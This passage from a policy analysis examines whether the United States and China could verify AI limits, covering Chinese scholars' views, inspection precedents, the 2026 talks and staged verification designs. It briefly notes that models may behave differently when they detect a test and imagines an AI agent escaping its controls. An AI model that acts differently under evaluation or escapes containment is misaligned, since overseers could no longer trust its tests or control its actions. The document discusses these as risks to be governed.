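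Dong thinks both governments have a reasonable complaint. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider has checked. Beijing cannot separate safety evaluations from the interests of American companies when American institutions designed those evaluations around the companies' closed models. Dong writes that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name".

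Dong's remedy is mostly technical. Before a company released a model, third parties would test whether it could write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Outsiders could use cryptography to confirm these records without seeing the company's data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

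These checks would show whether a model is safe, whereas an arms control inspector checks whether a country is keeping to a limit. A company could pass all of Dong's tests while training a far larger model elsewhere. Dong mentions on-site inspection only as history and does not propose counting chips or capping training runs. American advocates can fairly cite Dong as a Chinese scholar who accepts the principle of "verify, don't trust", but not as evidence that China would admit inspectors.

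Dong is also careful about the precedent. Models are opaque, they change quickly, and they may behave differently when they detect a test, so a single certificate would prove little. Checking would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Accepting this would be a big concession for Beijing, even if the checks covered only finished models.

Liu Chong directs a research center at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has links to the Ministry of State Security, so his views may be closer to official thinking than a university scholar's. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report on an article he published on September 28, he thinks AI develops too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He wants the two countries to track how the risks change and agree on a level of response for each stage. They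 would first need common definitions of dangerous autonomy, a security incident, and the point at which developers should slow or stop training.

That last definition is surprising two weeks after Guo's reply, because it assumes that developers should sometimes stop. It would also help inspectors, who cannot find a violation until somebody has defined one. But Liu's plan does not require either country to share model parameters or core technology, and as Báo Mới describes it, nobody would check a government's own account of its models. A hawk would ask who decides that a Chinese model has reached the stopping point. The definitions could also take years to negotiate, and a reluctant Beijing could use them as an excuse for delay, just as a reluctant Washington could use unfinished tools.

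Other scholars prefer firmer rules but not more intrusive checks. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a military hotline and explicit red lines that would stop AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy. Neither government has endorsed his proposals.

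Not all of Dong's colleagues agree that checks can come before trust. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center where Dong works, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that official talks probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to make progress. Xiao proposes shared evaluation methods, incident reporting and emergency contact points, but no inspectors. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not having publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

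### Why the country behind might refuse

By most American estimates, China is behind the United States in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six months behind the best American ones, and US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Not everyone in China accepts this. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, writes in *中美AI博弈* ("The China–US AI contest") that the two countries are at the same stage of development.

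A country that is behind has two reasons to be wary of inspectors. They would see its weaknesses, including how many chips it has, how many of those came from abroad, and where a shortage would hurt most. They might also learn its best techniques, since companies that stay within six months of the leader on a fraction of the computing power presumably use their chips very well. American companies have secrets to lose too, as Dodge and Hochberg fear, but revealing its strength would hurt the stronger country less. Soviet negotiators made a similar complaint in the 1950s, that inspection without disarmament was espionage.

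The other reason is that a limit might preserve the United States' lead, depending on what it limits. Suppose the United States has 1,600 units of computing power and China has 100. If a treaty froze both totals, the United States would keep its sixteenfold advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. If the treaty instead capped each model at 20 units, the United States could train 80 models of that size at once and China only five. The United States could still run many more experiments, but China would have a good chance of matching the size of the best American model.

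Export controls strengthen both worries. Beijing knows that Washington is trying to restrict China's supply of chips, because American officials and company heads say so openly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokehold. If Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to advanced chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

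The export controls would also make it risky for China to declare its chips, whether honestly or not. Chinese companies have sought restricted Nvidia chips through foreign cloud services, and smugglers have probably brought some into China. An honest declaration would show Washington which chips had got through, and serial numbers might lead investigators to the sellers. Washington could then close those routes while China remained bound by the limit. A dishonest declaration would violate the agreement from the start. The Soviet Union did not face this choice when it declared its SS-20 missiles in 1987, because the United States had never banned it from owning them.

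Washington could promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls, or offer to relax the controls as inspectors confirmed China's compliance. Either offer would probably do more to win China's consent than a better sensor would. But McGuire wants the controls kept out of the talks, and many hawks would see an amnesty for smuggled chips as a reward for smuggling.

Chinese officials publicly complain more about containment than about spying. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) objects to Washington "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and imposing sanctions on "fabricated grounds". The idea that China fears espionage is therefore mostly an inference from its position and its behavior in past negotiations.

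### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted foreign inspectors before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its declared chemical plants as it does those in other member countries. This is a useful precedent for AI because chemical plants, like data centers, hold trade secrets and can make permitted and prohibited products with similar equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects some of China's civil nuclear sites, but it chooses them from a list that China draws up. An AI agreement on those terms would let Beijing decide which data centers inspectors could visit.

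A more recent visit is weak evidence that China would accept inspection of its own activities. Between August 31 and September 5, 2026, the head of the OPCW and diplomats from 12 countries toured sites in Jilin province at China's invitation, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*. They went to see the disposal of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned there, and any government would be happy to show foreigners another country's violation.

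China was warier about inspections prompted by a suspected violation. In the negotiations for the 1996 test ban, it accepted that inspectors might visit the site of a suspected explosion, but it wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to approve each visit. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the council stopped it. The negotiators settled on requiring 30 votes in favor. China also opposed inspection requests based on national technical means, such as a country's own satellites, partly because this favored countries with better satellites and might legitimize spying. The treaty still allows such requests. China signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

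The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. China ratified that convention, so it has at least once accepted a legal duty to admit inspectors even if it objects. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

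China has been least willing to negotiate about its own nuclear weapons. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, because an enemy who knows where every missile is might hope to destroy them all at once. In July 2024 China broke off talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks and cited American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Trump said in May 2026 that Xi had responded very positively to a "denuclearization" proposal, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

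The Taiwan dispute is a bad sign for any AI agreement that needs continuous access, because an unrelated quarrel could suddenly end the inspections. The same diplomats may also be involved, since the arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists *Artificial Intelligence Issues* among its positions.

This record suggests that China is more willing to accept inspection when an international body carries it out, when every member faces the same rules, and when its most important weapons are not involved. AI could fail to meet the last condition, since Chen Yixin, the security minister, has written that AI now plays a key role in war. The two countries might also disagree about which international body to use. The Associated Press reports that in July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan.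 Washington would be very unlikely to accept inspections by that organization.

Inspectors would also face a secretive industry. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese AI companies withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, though American federal law doesn't require public disclosure either. The Chinese company Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities its model had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. Whistleblowing, the easiest verification method to set up, would probably work less well in China than in the United States.

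A serious accident might not make China more willing to accept inspection. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about letting companies release their most capable models openly, but China's handling of COVID-19 suggests to her that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. Such an incident could therefore lead China to restrict AI but also make it less willing to admit foreign inspectors.

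### What China could gain

A country that is behind may still have the most to gain from a verified limit, because the limit restricts the leader first. If both countries agreed not to go beyond today's American level, China could keep working until it reached that level. This might take six months, judging by the present gap, or about 12 by Gan's estimate, because China would have less to copy. Meanwhile, the United States would have to stop advancing, and Chinese inspectors could confirm that it had. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty, which is an attraction for Beijing.

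The race model by Roussel and colleagues gives this argument some support. In it, a laggard refused a pause that an equal competitor would have kept to, because the pause preserved the leader's advantage. A cap that let the laggard catch up should therefore make it more willing to hold back.

China also has something to fear from American models, as Chen's warning about Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems showed. Soviet leaders had a similar fear of the Pershing II missile and gave up a lot to have it removed. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a widely read post in which a DeepSeek researcher wrote that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. People who think this way might welcome a reliable check on American companies, though they would probably not want those companies' evaluators in their own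 offices.

Beijing might even want some of the inspection tools for itself. During its campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local officials proud of a successful AI company would have similar reasons to protect it, so if the central government sincerely meant to keep a limit, it would also need a way to check whether companies were obeying it.

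The nuclear record is the best evidence against this optimism. China had the same reason to want verified limits on the much larger American and Russian arsenals. It called for those limits, but it wanted the other two countries to go first and stayed out of the talks. A country that is behind benefits most from a limit on the leader alone. It has a reason to accept limits on itself only if it doubts it can catch up or thinks the race could end in disaster for everyone. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *Qiushi*'s warning suggests that some in the Party take the risk of disaster seriously.

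Terms that would attract Beijing would put off many hawks. A cap that let China catch up would end the American lead, which McGuire wants to widen. Under a freeze that preserved the lead, China would have to admit inspectors to certify that it was staying behind. Better verification would make either agreement easier to check, but the two governments would still have to agree on how large the American lead should be.

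## Agreements made without verification and ways to phase it in

The United States and China reached several understandings about AI in 2026 without sending inspectors or deciding how large the American lead should be. Insisting on verification therefore does not hold up all cooperation, but none of these understandings limits what either country may build.

### The talks of 2026

Officials had little to build on. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results modest and the nuclear statement the most significant of them.

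Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026. Afterwards Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), traces the renewed interest to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

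Hawks had not ruled out a dialogue. Before the summit, *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, advised Washington to treat the meeting as a "compliance checkpoint". It accepted limited cooperation if this served American interests and did not harm national security. A dialogue easily meets those conditions, because it only requires each government to attend.

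The first round was held in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the dialogue was part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This places AI safety alongside the dispute over chips, though MacCarthy and Schonander had advised both governments to keep the two separate. It also makes the dialogue vulnerable if the trade truce breaks down. The truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

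Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own account of the outcome. The table compares the White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
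| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |

The White House also said that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue but would matter more for a limit, because the two governments would have to agree on exactly what the limit covered.

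Anyone could see whether the dialogue met, but a breach of the incident channel would be harder to spot. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government that didn't report an incident could therefore say it was too small to report, or it might not have known about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents.

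An example with invented numbers suggests which warnings governments would send through the channel. Suppose that admitting an accident does a government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, while being mistaken for a deliberate attacker would do it 20. If a warning removes the risk of that mistake, the government should send one whenever the risk is above 5%. The risk would be well above that if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital. It would be below that if an agent escaped its controls inside an American company and got no further, since Beijing would have seen nothing to misinterpret. The channel could therefore prevent a crisis and still reveal very little about near misses, which may be the best evidence of how well each country controls its systems.

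Hawks had few complaints. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had expected the September summit to be a "maintenance check" on earlier commitments and mainly wanted Washington to avoid strategic concessions. McGuire said the limited results might be close to the most that was possible given the state of the relationship, though he thought dialogue could help build confidence. R Street had already asked for a crisis line.

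Bessent added in a speech in New York on November 10 that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). This was a forecast about future meetings, so it didn't commit either government to anything.

### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that nobody would launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while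 the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but the article mentions no military pledge. Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit, then told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

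*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) called the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". The phrase describes Shenzhen even better, because each government can tell its own public whatever it likes about an unwritten agreement.

A breach would be almost impossible to detect. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored. A missile launched by a person looks the same on radar as one launched by a machine. Even an inspector inside the command center might not be able to tell whether humans were in charge. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is too little time to really make the decision himself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure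 could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Nobody can check the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons either, but neither government has much reason to break it, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. In conventional war, though, the side that takes humans out of the loop may act faster. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI for this speed, and on September 30 US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the Shenzhen understanding, each military is therefore supposed to give up something it wants, with no assurance that the other will do the same.

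Bessent addressed the hawks' concerns in advance, saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The most recent talks have been between the two militaries, whose working groups on crisis communications and on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in November. The two sides were also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In early December Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

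### Whether verification was the obstacle

Little in this record suggests that a demand for verification blocked an otherwise achievable limit. On September 8 Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He objected that China would refuse, not that it would agree and then cheat. Trump objected to new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sacks did say that nobody could verify a deal, but he had other reasons for opposing one.

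The objections Bessent and Trump made in public may not have been their real ones, and Bessent might have raised verification if Beijing had offered a pause. But an advocate who dropped the demand for inspection in 2026 would still have had to answer those objections. There is also no example from that year of hawks accepting an unverified limit on AI development, because nobody with the power to agree to one proposed it.

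### The case for small steps

Some American analysts think agreements of this size are right for now. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable AI models in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. They base this on the 2024 nuclear statement. They think Biden and Xi negotiated when to announce it but not whether to comply, because each already wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

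In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would share warnings and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made its models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. A hawk could agree in principle but doubt that anyone can measure those percentages.

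Sheehan considers trust between the two countries unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials would not take their Chinese counterparts' word that China was testing for some danger. But after several meetings they could probably tell whether those counterparts had thought seriously about the danger, and this would help them predict what China might do.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more ambitious. It urges both governments to discuss the loss of human control directly and begin talking about how to slow AI development. It argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to listen, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

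The report proposed five results for the September talks. The governments agreed on one, an emergency line, and partly achieved a second by scheduling another round of talks. The AI outcomes they announced did not include the other three: a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a presidential statement about misalignment and loss of control.

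The proposal to publish research is the most interesting for anyone who worries about cheating. If American companies published their methods for controlling AI and Chinese companies published nothing, the United States might still be safer, because Chinese developers could use the methods. If so, the United States wouldn't need to verify that China was keeping its side of the agreement. However, some control methods also make a model more useful to customers, so a company that published them could lose business.

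These analysts disagree about what comes next. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after a gradual process had restored "a minimum level of trust", which is the opposite of the verify-first approach. The Center for American Progress wants to start with a narrow definition of danger and widen it later. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

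### The hotline and the naval agreement

Two Cold War agreements show that countries can achieve a lot with very little verification. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link.

The hotline's first major test was the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors in June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were on their way to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could watch the planes, and Johnson had a strong reason to tell the truth about them, because a misunderstanding could have been disastrous for him too.

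The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more persistent problem. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and forbade them to aim guns at passing ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

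Captains could see violations for themselves, so the agreement needed no inspectors. Dangerous encounters became less common, although in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The annual meetings continued through some very bad periods in US–Soviet relations.

The AI incident channel is much like the hotline. An AI counterpart to the naval agreement might bar companies from running cyberattack tests on computers connected to the open internet. If an agent escaped, the victim would often notice the break-in, but might struggle to trace the agent or to tell an accident from an attack. The rule would not slow down training, so hawks would lose nothing they value.

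Neither precedent guarantees that anyone will answer the line. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Center for American Progress acknowledges this mixed history but still thinks a line is worth having. Agreements of this kind can prevent an unwanted war, but they cannot slow down the AI race, because both sides want to win it.

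### The Biological Weapons Convention

Opponents of unverified limits can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The wider weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected otherwise but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,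 who directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

This history gives little reason to expect insiders to expose a secret AI project. Suppose that 1,000 senior people understood what the Soviet program was for, and that one of them defected in its first 15 years. Each person's chance of exposing it was then under 0.01% a year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 people would have about a 1% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 63% if each person had a 0.5% chance of reporting it that year. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and modern researchers can travel and communicate more easily than Soviet scientists could, but the Soviet case still shows that a closed state can keep a huge violation mostly secret for a long time.

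It also shows the weakness in Sheehan's hope that officials will learn a lot from talking to each other. Soviet biologists understood the dangers of anthrax extremely well, but their expertise didn't indicate whether their government was obeying the treaty.

The violation harmed the United States less than one might expect. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention, largely because his officials thought they added little to the nuclear arsenal. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974. Senators could accept a ban they could not verify because the country did not want the weapons and could deter an attack by other means. Hawks who expect AI to decide the contest with China want the United States to have it, and they doubt that other means could deter an attack that used it.

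The convention is therefore a much better argument against an unverified cap on training than against a hotline. It is also relevant to the lowest of Amodei's four levels, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The United States and China already belong to the convention, so such a ban would mostly repeat an existing promise for a new technology. That would make it easy to sign, but it would be hard to verify for the same reason the convention is.

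In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put defense and commercial secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectors, more than half a century after countries first signed it. Anyone who proposes signing an AI limit now and adding verification later has to explain why the verification would not fail to follow again.

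### Limiting only what governments can already see

An agreement could avoid the problem by covering only activities that each country can monitor by itself. The 1963 test ban did this by leaving out underground explosions. For AI, this would mean limiting large data centers, because satellites can find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts. Satellites cannot detect what the chips inside are doing, so the limit would have to be on the size of the site, not on training.

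Suppose a treaty capped every site at one gigawatt, enough for about a million H100s. To match one such site in secret, a cheater would need roughly 100 data centers small enough to escape notice. A hawk could therefore be confident in the limit without any Chinese inspector entering an American building.

But the limit would be very loose. A million H100s running at half speed perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. In 90 days they would reach

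5 × 10²⁰ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 4,000 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A developer could also link several permitted sites for a single training run, and research on better algorithms would continue without restriction, as underground nuclear tests did after 1963.

A government could lower the cap as its monitoring improved. But each reduction would have to be negotiated separately, and the companies that owned the larger sites would oppose it.

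### Signing now and tightening inspection by stages

The MIRI draft starts with people guarding the chips and later replaces the guards with better technology. A milder version could begin with declarations of large sites and chip numbers, then add cameras and power meters, and finally re-run samples of the declared work in a secure facility. The limit could become stricter at each stage, so that neither country gave up much more than it could check the other had given up.

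Nuclear inspections show that verification can be tightened after an agreement is made. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors focused on the material that countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program. In 1997 the agency approved a stronger agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access, and most members have since adopted it. But it took almost 30 years and the discovery in Iraq to bring about this change, and each country could still refuse it.

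Hawks worry most about the first stage, when the checks are weakest. Keeping that stage short limits how much China could gain by cheating. In Gan's model, a country that starts six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If that is roughly right, the United States could stop for six months and still be ahead at the end, even if China cheated from the first day. But in the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so a six-month trial would be too long.

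Chip controls would therefore let the United States accept a longer trial period, which gives an advocate something to offer McGuire. But the calculation depends on American companies being able to restart at full speed, and they might not be able to if their engineers had moved to other work.

The treaty should also specify what happens if the second stage doesn't begin. If the limit continues, a cheater benefits from delaying the inspectors, as the Soviet Union benefited from having none. If the limit expires automatically, hawks know the latest date by which the United States will be free of it. The drawback is that a government that regrets signing can escape the limit by obstructing the second stage. But everyone could see it doing so, and the two countries would already have had some months of restraint.

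### Testing the tools together first

Governments could also test verification equipment together before they negotiate a limit. The Group of Scientific Experts prepared for the nuclear test ban this way, though it worked for 18 years before negotiations started. Beijing may be open to joint testing. Before the September talks, state media wrote about "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and the Center for American Progress wants a working group to find out what that means. Testing what a model can do is different from checking whether a country keeps a limit, but the same laboratories could do some of both.

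Power meters would be a practical place to start. Gargiulo and Kimpson each ran experiments on a single Nvidia H200. According to The Straits Times, that is the most advanced chip China can buy from Nvidia with a license. Engineers in both countries could therefore run the same test on the same hardware without any change to export controls.

In a useful test, Chinese engineers would try to hide a training run from an American detector, and American engineers would try to hide one from a Chinese detector. Both governments should first agree on what result would satisfy them. If a detector misses 1% of hidden runs, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is

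0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

About 300 trials without a miss would therefore give 95% confidence that the detector misses less than 1% of the time. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training, which supports a miss rate below about 1.6% if the trials were independent. But his hypothetical operator did not adapt to the detector, whereas motivated engineers from a rival country would.

AI development would continue at full speed during such a test, so a hawk would give up no progress, and he would learn how Chinese engineers would try to cheat. The Chinese would also learn the weaknesses of the American detector, so both sides would have to assume that anything they tested was no longer secret. If a government had agreed on the passing score beforehand, it would at least find it embarrassing to call a tool inadequate after it passed.

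The designs differ most in what happens if verification technology arrives late.

| Design | Limited from the first day | If better tools arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before the deal | Nothing | Both countries keep racing |
| Limit on what is visible | The size of large data centers | The same loose limit continues |
| Stages without an expiry date | Whatever the first stage covers | The limit continues with weak checks |
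| Stages with an expiry date | Whatever the first stage covers | The limit ends on a known date |
| Joint tests before a deal | Nothing | Both countries keep racing, but know what failed |

A government could combine these approaches by capping the size of data centers now, testing power meters at the same time, and using the results to decide whether to begin a six-month trial of a stricter limit. McGuire might accept the tests, since he wants to create the conditions for an agreement and the tests wouldn't affect chip controls. R Street would probably object once the tests produced a number that Washington had promised to respect.
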